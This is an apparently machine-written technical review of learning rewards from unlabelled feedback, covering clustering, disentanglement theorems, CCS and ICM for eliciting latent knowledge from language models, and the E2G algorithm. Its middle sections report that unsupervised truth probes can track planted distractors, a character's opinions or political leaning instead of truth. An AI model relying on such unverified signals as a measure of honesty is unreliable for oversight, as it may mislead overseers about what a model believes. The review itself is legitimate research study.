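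Consistency is also open to dispute. *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues, 2026) explains that shrinking distances unevenly inside a group can turn it into two obvious groups, yet consistency requires the function to keep treating it as one. The paper instead lets the algorithm return a hierarchy, with groups nested inside larger groups, and proves that versions of all three properties are then compatible. Infinitely many methods satisfy them and can disagree widely, but any finite number of these methods share the groups that are sufficiently well separated. This helps a speaker whose owner makes two very different sounds. If the owner's reactions are more varied, the hierarchy can divide them at several levels, and the designer still has to decide which level corresponds to reward.

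Kleinberg's theorem and the ten-task theorem describe different difficulties. Kleinberg's theorem concerns how a clustering function behaves across different sets of distances, and none of its three properties refers to a correct division. A designer can avoid this result by dropping a property. Each of the ten tasks has a correct division into success and failure, but the feedback's marginal distribution doesn't determine which division is correct. Dropping a property or fixing the number of groups can't change that. Kleinberg's theorem applies to clustering in general, but it doesn't prevent anyone from separating hums from clicks.

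### Reviews that split by topic before sentiment

Researchers can use product reviews to test whether satisfaction is usually the strongest pattern in text feedback. The reviews resemble typed replies to a chatbot, and researchers can check the clusters against the star ratings. Dasgupta and Ng (2014), in *Which Clustering Do You Want?*, used five collections of 2,000 reviews, each half positive and half negative. They measured the similarity of two reviews by the number of words they shared, after removing very rare and very common words. They then applied spectral clustering, which gives similar reviews similar values on a numerical scale and then cuts the scale in two. The method yields several such scales. One gives the strongest split, and each of the others gives a weaker split along a different dimension.

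For books, the strongest split separated words such as "history", "modern" and "reference" from words such as "plot", "character" and "ending", which roughly divided non-fiction from novels. A weaker split separated "loved" and "enjoyed" from "bad" and "waste".

Dasgupta and Ng showed the word lists for four splits to five computer science students, told them that the goal was sentiment, and asked them to pick the best match. The students took five or six minutes per collection and were unanimous on four of the five collections. The table shows how often the strongest split and the students' choice matched the true ratings, along with the decoder slope that each accuracy implies. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, the slope is twice the accuracy, minus 1.

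| Reviews of | Strongest split: accuracy | Strongest split: slope | Students' choice: accuracy | Students' choice: slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 70.9% | 0.42 | 70.9% | 0.42 |
| Kitchen appliances | 69.7% | 0.39 | 69.7% | 0.39 |
| Books | 58.9% | 0.18 | 69.5% | 0.39 |
| DVDs | 55.3% | 0.11 | 70.8% | 0.42 |
| Electronics | 50.8% | 0.02 | 65.8% | 0.32 |

Sentiment was the strongest pattern in only two of the five collections. In the electronics reviews, the strongest split was almost unrelated to sentiment. If those reviews were a learner's feedback, and the decoder's mistakes didn't depend on the context or action, a learner using that split would need roughly 3,900 times as much data as one with a perfect decoder. With the split the students chose, it would need about 10 times as much. The same method reached 93.7 percent on newsgroup posts about politics or cryptography, so the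 weak results come from the difficulty of finding sentiment, not from a general inability to cluster text.

Dasgupta and Ng also combined pairs of collections, such as books with DVDs, into sets of 4,000 reviews that could be split by product or sentiment. All five students identified product as the strongest split in all four sets and found sentiment among the weaker ones. Dasgupta and Ng mention the writer's mood, gender and age as other ways someone might want to divide texts, but their experiments cover only topic and sentiment.

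These findings partly support the case for clustering. Every collection contained a usable reward signal, and a few minutes of the students' attention brought it out. A standard learning method needed an average of 275 hand-labelled documents per collection to match the result. But the students supplied information that clustering had not: they chose which split concerned sentiment and marked one of its two word lists as positive. A ready-made dictionary of positive and negative words, used in place of the students, picked the right split in all five collections, but it too was compiled by people who knew what the words meant.

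With a language model, researchers can specify in a sentence which pattern to group feedback by. WildReward sorted chatbot users' replies by satisfaction, using a written description of five levels that also ordered the groups from bad to good. A written criterion like this solves the problem of competing patterns when the model understands the language of the replies, but not when the feedback is an unfamiliar person's hums, because a description of satisfaction doesn't include how that person sounds when satisfied.

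### Groups of people and groups of outcomes

A growing body of work clusters people or animals by what they want, which can look like a solution to the same problem. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) clusters unlabelled trajectories, which are records of successive positions and movements. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. The method assumes that each trajectory comes from an individual with one of K reward functions and one of H "temperatures", which measure how randomly the individual acts. For example, two storks may both want to fly south, but the one with the higher temperature takes more detours.

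Zhu and colleagues proved that the distribution of trajectories determines the reward functions, the temperatures, the number of each and their proportions, up to relabelling. The theorem requires a known environment in which every state is reachable from every other. It also fixes the scale of the rewards, because doubling both the reward and the temperature leaves behaviour unchanged. Trajectories of at least 2KH|S| − 1 steps are long enough, where KH is the number of reward-temperature combinations and |S| is the number of possible states. For two rewards, two temperatures and a grid of 25 cells, that is 199 steps. On 140 migrations by 79 white storks, their method favoured four reward classes and three temperatures. Younger birds were more likely to belong to a class that headed southwest.

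Here the groups have a direction, meaning that the method identifies which places a stork prefers and which it avoids. The direction comes from the assumption that individuals tend to choose actions that serve their goals. In the model, an action's probability grows with its value divided by the temperature. If a stork flies south four times as often as it stays, the model assigns a higher value to flying south. A stork with the opposite reward and a negative temperature would behave identically, because it would prefer to stay but systematically choose the worse option. Zhu and colleagues' model excludes this possibility by allowing only positive temperatures.

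An interactive learner can't make this assumption about its own actions. The smart speaker picks programmes at random while it collects data, so its choices aren't evidence of anyone's preferences. The assumption could apply to the owner's deliberate actions, such as switching the speaker off, but a designer would need to know what those actions achieve for the owner. A hum or an EEG response has no such known effect.

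Other methods get the direction from labels. Companies often train chatbots on comparisons in which a person marks the better of two answers. In the usual model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied a version where the reward also depends on a list of numbers summarizing each user's tastes. They swapped the preferred and rejected answers in every one of a user's comparisons and gave the result to the model as an imaginary user with opposite tastes. When the model had learned something about individual users, the average values in the summary changed sign. The labels thus completely determine the direction, and reversing them all would reverse the reward.

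Kim and Kim also found that groups of people don't always appear as clusters. The summaries cleanly separated two types of user in a simple data set about pets, but merged into one cluster in more varied data, with two or four types of user who cared about qualities such as honesty or helpfulness. The model could predict most choices from the answers alone, so it ignored who was choosing. Kim and Kim designed their method to prevent this.

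The groups an algorithm finds in feedback can correspond to different people instead of to success and failure. Suppose two people share the speaker. One hums or clicks her tongue, and the other claps or sighs. An algorithm that looks for two groups may well separate the two people, since each person's sounds have a good deal in common. A designer who marked one group as success would then be training the speaker to provoke reactions from one housemate. Knowing who made each sound lets the designer look for two groups within each person's reactions, but it doesn't show whether claps are better than sighs.

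### What a good fit can establish

Feedback data can at least test a proposed grouping. If a model with two groups predicts new recordings much better than a model with one, the groups are real. Model comparison can also detect small differences. In one simulation, Zhu and colleagues generated trajectories from two rewards and two temperatures. They then fitted the correct model and a rival with four rewards and a single temperature, which represented differences in randomness as differences in preference. With 1,000 steps per trajectory, the rival's log-likelihood per action was worse by a median of only about 0.002. That difference adds up over hundreds of long trajectories, and the method usually chose the correct numbers of rewards and temperatures.

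The comparison worked because the two models predicted different trajectories. Comparing how well models fit the data can't show whether hums mean pleasure or annoyance, because both interpretations can explain the same recordings equally well.

Competing patterns create a different problem, because one grouping does fit better, but for reasons unrelated to reward. The split between near and distant sounds may be sharper than the split between hums and clicks, and may recur perfectly in next month's recordings. The split between non-fiction and novels fits book reviews better than the split between satisfied and disappointed readers. A good fit is evidence that a pattern exists, but it doesn't measure whether the speaker did what its owner wanted. A designer who treats the best-fitting split as the reward is also assuming that, in this setting, nothing else varies as much as people's satisfaction.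 That assumption may hold for a user who has agreed to give only two signals, but it was false for three of the five collections of reviews.

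## The case for learned representations, and what they leave undecided

Some of the failures in the review experiments may have occurred because Dasgupta and Ng compared texts by counting shared words. Two reviews of the same headphones share many words even if one buyer loved them and the other returned them. If each review were instead represented by how positive it was, even a simple clustering algorithm would separate satisfied buyers from disappointed ones. A supporter of unsupervised learning can therefore argue that clustering needs better features, and that neural networks can now learn them.

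The argument also applies to sounds. A raw recording is a long list of air-pressure readings, and if the same hum starts a hundredth of a second later, almost every reading in the list changes. A network trained on many voices might give both recordings nearly the same short description.

A representation is a function φ that turns a raw observation y into a list of numbers φ(y) from which simple methods can more easily extract useful information. For example, an engineer might choose to represent a sound by one number, its pitch. In a learned representation, a neural network computes the numbers, and training adjusts the network to improve a score called the training objective.

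### What an unsupervised objective rewards

An autoencoder is a network that compresses each observation into a short code and then rebuilds the observation from the code. It is trained to make the rebuilt version close to the original. A variational autoencoder is also trained to make its codes follow a simple distribution chosen in advance, usually a bell curve for each number in the code.

Neither part of this score refers to reward. If a television is on when the smart speaker's owner reacts with a faint tongue click, a short code may keep the television's noise and drop the click, because omitting the noise would make the reconstruction much worse, while omitting the click would barely change it.

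One way to improve the objective is to use the fact that the causes of a sound often vary independently. For example, the owner's pleasure may be unrelated to her distance from the microphone. A representation is called disentangled if each of its numbers tracks just one such cause, so that a change in the owner's distance changes only one number. With a disentangled representation, the designer would only have to find the number that tracks pleasure.

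Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no unsupervised method can achieve this for every possible source of data. A bell-curve example shows why. Let z₁ be the owner's pleasure and z₂ her distance, both measured from their averages and scaled so that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. They are independent, and together they determine the sound, y = g(z₁, z₂). Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

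u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

Each new number has mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is half the variance of z₂ minus half the variance of z₁, which is zero. For bell curves like these, zero covariance means independence. The rotated pair therefore has the same distribution as the original pair.

In a second household, pleasure could be u₁ and distance u₂, with the sound produced by undoing the rotation and then applying g. Its recordings would have the same distribution as the first household's. A method that uses only recordings must therefore learn the same representation for both. If that representation separates pleasure from distance in the first household, it mixes them in the second.

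The rotation lowers the decoder's slope. Suppose success means above-average pleasure, and the designer's decoder outputs 1 when z₁ is positive. The decoder is always right in the first household but right only three times in four in the second, where its slope is 0.5. Larger rotations lower the slope further. At 90 degrees the decoder measures distance instead of pleasure, and its slope is zero. At 180 degrees it outputs 1 when pleasure is below average, and its slope is −1.

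The general theorem extends this to any two or more independent factors that have a probability density. The proof transforms each factor to follow a bell curve, rotates the result so that every new number depends on every old one, and then converts back to the original distributions. Infinitely many rotations work. The theorem applies to degrees of pleasure, but not directly to a yes-or-no reward, which has no density. The ten digit tasks show that the distribution of feedback can leave a yes-or-no reward undetermined too.

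Real data might still have a structure that favours the right representation. Locatello and colleagues looked for signs of this by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven collections of images with known factors. The choice of method explained only 37 percent of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 percent, and the rest came from the random seed used in training. Some models did well, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify them without labels, and measures such as reconstruction error helped little. Settings that had worked on one collection matched or beat a random choice in only 59.3 percent of trials on another.

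Locatello and colleagues concluded that researchers should state which extra assumptions or forms of supervision their methods use. They suggested letting the learner interact with its surroundings, recording which observations belong together, or using the order in which observations arrive.

### When recovery up to relabelling is enough

Later models use this kind of extra structure to recover hidden variables. *Identifiable Latent Bandits* (Balcıoğlu, Mwai and colleagues, 2024) considers patients with a chronic illness. Each patient has a fixed hidden state z, a list of numbers. At every visit, the doctor takes measurements that depend on z and some random variation. The function that produces the measurements is unknown and may be curved, but it never gives two different states the same measurements. The learner also knows which patient each record came from, unlike in the bell-curve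 example.

Their method trains a network to guess which patient a set of measurements belongs to. The random variation follows a bell curve with the same variance σ² for everyone. If zₜ is the patient's state at one visit, including that variation, the logarithm of the odds that the visit belongs to patient i instead of patient j is

(zᵢ − zⱼ) · zₜ / σ² + a constant.

This is a weighted sum of the hidden numbers in zₜ. If the patients differ in enough ways, a network that predicts all these odds correctly must contain the hidden numbers up to an invertible affine map, which can stretch, flip, mix and shift them but not bend them. Balcıoğlu and colleagues proved this for unlimited data, assuming the number of hidden dimensions is known.

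A doctor can choose treatments with the hidden state in this form because the doctor also observes how patients respond. Suppose the state is a single number z, drug A has an average benefit of 3z, and drug B has an average benefit of −z. The network learns w = −2z, which has the wrong sign and scale. Regressing the observed benefits on w gives −1.5w for drug A and 0.5w for drug B. For a patient with z = 2, w is −4, and the predicted benefits are 6 and −2, the correct values. The regression coefficients correct for the network's change of sign and scale. Balcıoğlu and colleagues proved that this works whenever the average reward is a linear function of the state.

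In interaction-grounded learning, the learner has no observed rewards to use in the regression. If the hidden variable is the reward itself, the learner might recover w = 5r + 2 or w = −5r + 2. The first ranks policies correctly, but the second reverses the ranking, so the learner selects the worst policy, as it would with a negative-slope decoder. With several hidden variables, the affine map may also mix reward with distance, as the rotation did.

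| What remains unknown | Hidden state, with rewards observed | Hidden variable is the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Positive scale and shift | No effect on decisions | No effect on decisions |
| Sign | No effect on decisions | May select the worst policy |
| How several hidden numbers are mixed | No effect if rewards are linear in the state | May optimize something other than reward |

Xie and colleagues drew a similar contrast in their 2022 paper. In some reinforcement learning problems, the learner must work out which of a few hidden states, such as rooms, each camera image shows. It can number the rooms arbitrarily because it still receives a reward in each one. In interaction-grounded learning, it must also work out which hidden state means success.

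### Searching for truth in a language model

Language models are a demanding test of the case for learned representations. They learn from enormous amounts of text in which people discuss what is true, helpful or kind, so their representations may already contain the judgement a designer wants. Researchers have often tested this with truth, which resembles a yes-or-no reward and can be checked afterwards against known answers.

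*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). The method writes out yes-or-no questions such as "Is Lima in Peru?" twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The language model processes both versions, and the researchers record its activations, the numbers it computes internally. They subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from the activations of each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", which reduces the effect of the final word itself.

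They then train a probe, a small function that takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it to a number between 0 and 1. Call its output p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training minimizes the average over all questions of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second is small when at least one output is close to 0, which prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for every statement. The two terms total 0.01 for outputs of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.25 when both outputs are 0.5.

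On ten sets of questions, CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy across five models. Asking the models directly and correcting for their bias towards particular answers gave 67.2 percent, and a probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7 percent. Starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions reduced one model's direct accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS's accuracy on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 percent.

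The results also support clustering. When Burns and colleagues simply clustered the differences between the "Yes" and "No" activations, they got about 70 percent accuracy, almost as high as CCS. A good representation and a clever pairing of inputs made truth one of the strongest patterns in the data.

However, the CCS score is the same if the probe calls every true statement false and every false statement true. Burns and colleagues used the correct answers to choose between the two readings, as researchers do when they grade clusters. The wrong choice would turn 71.2 percent accuracy into 28.8 percent. They noted that conjunctions could in principle identify the false group. Joining a statement from each group with "and" always produces a false statement, so whichever group it falls into is the false one. This works because "and" has the same meaning for the designer and in the model, whereas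 a speaker's owner has no comparable way to combine a hum with a click.

### Other features that satisfy the same objective

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS objective isn't specific to truth. For any yes-or-no feature h of the questions, such as whether a question contains an even number of letters, there is a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Its two outputs always add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the score are zero. No probe can do better, including one that detects truth perfectly.

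A second theorem covers probes with less extreme outputs. Any probe can be changed to give any other classification of the questions by replacing p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ wherever the two classifications differ. Once the score is slightly corrected to treat 0 and 1 alike, the new probe has exactly the same score as the old one.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but a weighted sum of activations may not be able to express them, and training may not find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore planted distracting features in the text and checked what the methods found. In one experiment, they asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, about the sentiment of film reviews and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Every unsupervised method's accuracy on sentiment fell to chance, 50 percent. Two standard methods, k-means and principal component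 analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variation, mostly sorted the prompts by the added word. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, identified the word perfectly.

A more realistic distractor was the opinion of Alice, a character described in the prompt as an expert on film reviews. Her opinions were random, but the unsupervised methods predicted them instead of the reviews' sentiment. In another experiment, according to the prompt, Alice disliked capitalism and gave wrong answers whenever a text was about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer for those texts but usually classified other topics correctly. PCA and k-means remained accurate in that experiment.

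The distractors didn't always mislead the unsupervised methods. When the task was to identify a text's topic, "Banana" and "Shed" mostly didn't affect k-means and PCA. A model trained to follow instructions was also more resistant, and Alice had to repeat her opinion several times to have a similar effect. Probes trained with correct labels worked well throughout, so the activations still contained the right answer even when the unsupervised methods found something else.

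If a model contained only a few features that behave like truth, a person could inspect them all and choose the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. The researchers hypothesize that more sophisticated consistency tests will also have difficulty telling these beliefs from the truth.

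### Reward models without human labels

More recent methods get much closer to human supervision by using the model's understanding of a written task. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM). Elicitation here means getting a model to apply a concept it has already learned. The method gives a model a collection of claims and searches for a set of true-or-false labels with a high value of

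U = α · P − I.

P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. I counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both being labeled true, and α sets the balance between P and I. The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the others, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises, and occasionally if U falls, to avoid getting stuck at a local maximum.

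Wen and colleagues then trained models on the resulting labels. These models reached 77.0 percent accuracy at checking solutions to school mathematics problems, compared with 78.1 percent for models trained on correct labels. On a test of common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9 and 92.0 percent. Training on ICM's labels beat training on crowdworkers' labels for judging which of two chatbot answers was more helpful and harmless. ICM reached 80 percent at telling whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, while people reached 60 percent.

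They also used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of answers without human help, then trained a reward model on those labels. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers during training, and they used this one to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) later used ICM to train a reward model for moral judgements. Its accuracy was 71.3 to 75.4 percent, close to that of a model trained on human labels.

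ICM also addresses the direction problem that CCS left open. Swapping "true" and "false" throughout a set of labels would leave the contradictions between paired claims largely unchanged, but a language model has learned what the two words mean and assigns the correct version a higher probability. When Wen and colleagues deliberately started the search with wrong labels, accuracy fell only moderately. The direction therefore comes from what the model has learned about language and from the person who wrote the task description. For the Claude assistant, the task was to judge which answer was more helpful, harmless and honest.

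This knowledge doesn't help with a preference that it gives no reason to expect. Wen and colleagues invented a person who likes poems that mention the sun, and had a model judge which of two poems was better without giving it this information. ICM did no better than guessing. Wen and colleagues call such a concept not salient to the model, meaning the model doesn't naturally associate it with the task. The knowledge doesn't help with an unfamiliar person's hums for the same reason.

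Designers can also supply the direction through the comparisons they use for training. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a reward model for image descriptions from web captions. They changed one fact in each caption, such as the colour of a fence, and trained a small scoring function on a fixed network's activations to prefer the original. Training used no human preference labels, but labelled data helped them choose which layer of the network to read. The largest version beat GPT-4o by 6.6 percentage points on VL-RewardBench, a test of reward models for images and text.

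The choice of comparisons determined what the scoring function learned. Li and colleagues divided their altered captions into two sets and trained a separate function on each. The two functions tied on a benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at detecting invented details. In another test, they trained a function to prefer captions written by people over captions written by a model. The two kinds of caption also differed in length and style, and the preference the designers chose was the wrong one for judging accuracy. The resulting function scored below chance and favoured captions with more invented details.

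Agreement among a model's own answers can also provide a reward. In the simplest method, a model answers the same question several times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. This reinforces the most common answer whether or not it is correct, so if six answers out of ten share the same mistake, training reinforces that mistake. Wen and colleagues note that related methods, which train a model to be more certain of its answers, have mostly been tested on mathematics and coding with one family of models. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains that agreement can help because a pretrained model is a good guide to which sets of answers are plausible, so favouring coherent answers reduces overfitting to a small number of labels. It calls the complete training process semi-supervised because it still uses labels. In *Unsupervised Process Reward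 Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge individual steps of reasoning without labelled steps or known final answers. Using it to choose among answers beat majority voting by up to 6.9 percent. For the smart speaker, as with the two microphones, agreement would not show whether the owner liked the programme.

### Tests with stronger distractions

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argued that earlier tests had been too easy. In many of them, truth was the most salient feature, true and false examples were equally common, and every question had a definite answer. They built tests without these advantages and tried CCS, PCA and several prompting methods, including a method related to ICM that takes less compute. Unlike Wen and colleagues, they did not test methods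 that retrain the language model.

One test measured how often the methods chose the correct solution to a mathematics problem over an incorrect one. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The loss of accuracy thus depended on how much the distraction stood out to the model.

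The methods failed more clearly on political statements. Canavan and colleagues asked whether each statement was factually correct, but the answers from nearly every method, including a probe trained with correct labels on an easier task, matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched the facts. The only exceptions were methods that combined many PCA directions. Naming the desired concept in the prompt, which had worked well for ICM, was not enough to make the methods use it.

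Uneven data also caused problems, which matters for a learner that acts at random and so mostly fails. Canavan and colleagues trained methods on computer commands that were all or almost all safe, then tested whether the methods ranked safe commands above malicious ones. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. No method trained without labels scored above 0.75, while a probe trained with labels from an easier task scored 0.87 on the larger of two models. On mathematics problems, CCS and PCA did as well or better when trained only on wrong solutions, but much worse when trained only on correct ones.

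Canavan and colleagues also tried combining many probes and adding labels from easier tasks, and found that both helped in some cases but neither was reliable. Like Burns and colleagues, they used the correct answers to decide which end of an unsupervised probe's scale meant "true". A designer with only unlabelled feedback may not notice that a probe is tracking political leaning until its decisions cause harm.

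## The case for interaction: learning the decoder and the policy together

Clustering and learned representations use only the feedback, so they ignore the record every interactive learner has of what it did before each reaction. Suppose the smart speaker chooses among ten kinds of programme, and only one suits each time of day. While it chooses at random, its recordings may split more sharply into loud and soft sounds, depending on where the owner is standing, than into hums and clicks. But no choice of programmes makes loud sounds more common. Playing the right programme at the right time could raise hums from a tenth of all reactions to nearly all of them, and a sound the speaker can elicit so reliably is probably the sign of success.

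Interaction-grounded learning uses this idea. The learner searches for a policy and a reward decoder together, rather than first deciding what the sounds mean. It keeps the pair with the largest gap between the decoded reward the policy earns and the decoded reward random actions earn.

### Full conditional independence

For the search to work, the learner has to assume something about where feedback comes from. In their 2021 paper, Xie and colleagues assumed that the feedback depends on the context and the action only through the latent reward:

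P(y | x, a, r) = P(y | r).

This is full conditional independence. In the speaker example, it means that a pleased owner makes the same mix of sounds whatever the time of day and whether the speaker played news or music. She may hum on only nine of every ten occasions when she is pleased, as long as that rate stays the same across times and programmes. The assumption fails if she hums along to music she dislikes. Later methods relax it, and the one that Xie and colleagues published in 2022 lets the feedback depend on the action as well as the reward.

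### The product formula

A learner might simply choose the policy π and decoder ψ with the highest average decoded reward. A decoder that outputs 1 for every sound would then win with any policy. To prevent this, Xie and colleagues subtract the average that the same decoder gives to a policy π_bad, which the designer knows to perform badly. Usually π_bad is the uniform policy. The learner maximizes the difference, the decoded advantage:

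L(π, ψ) = E[ψ(y)] under π − E[ψ(y)] under π_bad.

A decoder that gives every sound the same score now has an advantage of zero.

To see what this quantity measures, let g be the decoder's average output after success and f its average output after failure, so that the slope Δψ is g − f. A policy π succeeds with probability V(π) and fails otherwise, which gives

E[ψ(y)] under π = V(π) · g + (1 − V(π)) · f = f + V(π) · Δψ.

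This step needs full conditional independence, because it uses the same g and f for every policy. If the owner hummed along to music she disliked, f would be higher for a policy that played more music, and the policy would look better than it was. With the assumption in place, the same calculation for the bad policy gives f + V(π_bad) · Δψ. Subtracting cancels f and leaves

L(π, ψ) = (V(π) − V(π_bad)) · Δψ.

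The learner can estimate the left side from its records, although it can't measure either factor on the right.

The policy affects only one factor and the decoder only the other, so a decoder's mistakes shrink every policy's advantage in the same proportion. Suppose the bad policy has value 0.1 and two candidates have values 0.3 and 0.7. A perfect decoder gives them advantages of 0.2 and 0.6. A poor decoder with a slope of 0.5 gives them 0.1 and 0.3, which keeps them in the same order. One decoder with a positive slope is therefore enough to compare all the policies. Likewise, any policy better than the bad one is enough to compare decoders, since the decoder with the largest slope gives it the largest advantage. If the owner's position is unrelated to her pleasure, a decoder that tracks position gives every policy an advantage of zero, even if position divides the recordings sharply.

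The product is also positive when both factors are negative. If the learner can pick the most favourable decoder for each policy, the advantage grows as a policy improves on π_bad, but it also grows as a policy gets worse than π_bad, because an inverted decoder counts the extra failures as successes. The search therefore ranks policies correctly only among those better than π_bad, and it finds the right policy and decoder only if π_bad fails often enough to keep the inverted pair's advantage small.

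Statisticians know the same algebra from classification with unreliable labels. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2021), in *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning*, consider two collections of examples that mix the same two classes in proportions θ and θ′. A classifier learns to tell the collections apart as if each were pure. Its observed balanced error, which is the average of its error rates on the two collections, equals

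(θ − θ′) · (true balanced error) + a constant.

The classifier that best separates the collections therefore also best separates the classes, and the learner needs to know only which of θ and θ′ is larger. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015) had already shown that a learner can minimize balanced error in this way. Lu and colleagues needed the proportions because they wanted the ordinary error rate, but ranking classifiers by balanced error does not require them. In interaction-grounded learning, the two collections are the feedback under π and under π_bad, and the learner can also look for a policy that makes one of them purer.

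### The ten tasks solved

In each of the ten tasks behind the 2021 theorem, a different digit means success, and random guessing has value 0.1. In task 3, a decoder that marks only threes has a slope of 1, and the best policy with that decoder is always right, so the pair's advantage is (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9. A decoder that marks only sevens has a slope of −1/9, and the best policy with that decoder is always wrong, so the pair's advantage is (0 − 0.1) × (−1/9), or about 0.011. In task 7 the two advantages are swapped, so the learner chooses the decoder that marks threes in task 3 and the one that marks sevens in task 7.

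The table extends the comparison to decoders that mark several digits. Each entry is the largest advantage that any policy can reach with that decoder.

| Digits marked as success | Advantage if the true success digit is among them | Advantage if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.033 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.056 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The decoder that marks only the true success digit does better than every alternative, so the learner does not need to hedge by marking nine digits.

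The tasks differ in how the feedback changes with the policy. A policy with accuracy v produces the success digit with frequency v and each other digit with frequency (1 − v)/9. A learner that always guesses right sees the success digit in every round, but no policy can make any other digit appear in more than a ninth of rounds.

The learner doesn't have to run each policy to see this change. In some of the random rounds it has already recorded, the guess is the one a given policy would have made, and the learner can pick out those rounds. Of 60,000 random rounds in task 3, about 6,000 contain the guess that matches the digit in the image, and the feedback in all of them is a 3. Under the decoder that marks threes, the policy "name the digit in the image" therefore has an average decoded reward of 1, compared with 0.1 across all the records. For the policy "name the next digit up", the learner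 picks out a different 6,000 rounds, in which the feedback contains no threes and roughly equal numbers of the other nine digits. The marginal distribution of feedback is the same in task 7, but the feedback in the rounds where the guess matches the image is always a 7.

Selecting rounds in this way can mislead a learner that considers too many policies. Because every context image is different, some elaborate policy will agree with the random guess in exactly the rounds that happened to show a 7. On the stored data, that policy and the decoder that marks sevens have an advantage of 0.9, as much as the correct pair, even though the policy would do no better than chance on new images. Xie and colleagues' guarantee therefore depends on a statistical error ε, which shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of rounds and grows with the logarithm of the number of policies and decoders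 considered. Once ε is small enough to rule out the upside-down pair, the learned policy's value is within 2ε/Δψ of the best policy's, where Δψ is the slope of the best decoder.

### E2G and its regret

A speaker in someone's home can't spend 60,000 rounds playing random programmes before it starts to be useful. For learning during use, Xie and colleagues designed E2G, short for Explore-Exploit Ground learning. It repeats three steps:

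1. Take one random action and store the context, action and feedback.
2. Find the policy and decoder with the largest decoded advantage on all the stored random rounds.
3. Follow that policy for a number of rounds, then return to the first step.

At the start, E2G skips the third step and only explores, because with little data the upside-down pair can have the larger estimated advantage, and a policy based on that estimate would favor actions that fail. This phase lasts about 2K²/η² rounds times a logarithmic term, where K is the number of actions and η is the amount by which the best pair's advantage exceeds V(π_bad), the largest advantage an upside-down pair can have. In the ten tasks, η is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the phase lasts about 310 rounds times the logarithmic term.

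A designer who doesn't know η can use the same ceiling to test whether the decoder is reversed, without observing any rewards. If random guesses succeed a tenth of the time, a pair with a reversed decoder can't have a true advantage above 0.1. If the estimated advantage exceeds 0.1 by more than the statistical error, the designer can conclude that the decoder isn't reversed.

After the exploration phase, E2G follows its current policy for longer and longer stretches. The standard way to measure the cost of learning is regret, which is the reward the best policy would have been expected to earn over T rounds minus the reward the learner is expected to earn:

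Regret(T) = T · V(π*) − E[total reward over T rounds].

If the best policy succeeds nine times in ten and the learner succeeds 800 times in 1,000 rounds, its regret is 100. Xie and colleagues proved that, apart from constants and logarithmic terms, E2G's regret is at most

K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) / Δψ + 2K²/η².

The second part is the regret from the initial exploration, which doesn't grow with T. The exponent 2/3 comes from the schedule. After i random rounds, the policy's loss per round is proportional to 1/√i, so E2G can follow it for about √i rounds with a roughly constant total loss. After n repetitions it has played about n^(3/2) rounds, so T rounds contain about T^(2/3) repetitions. A thousandfold increase in T therefore multiplies the regret by 100, and the average regret per round falls to a tenth.

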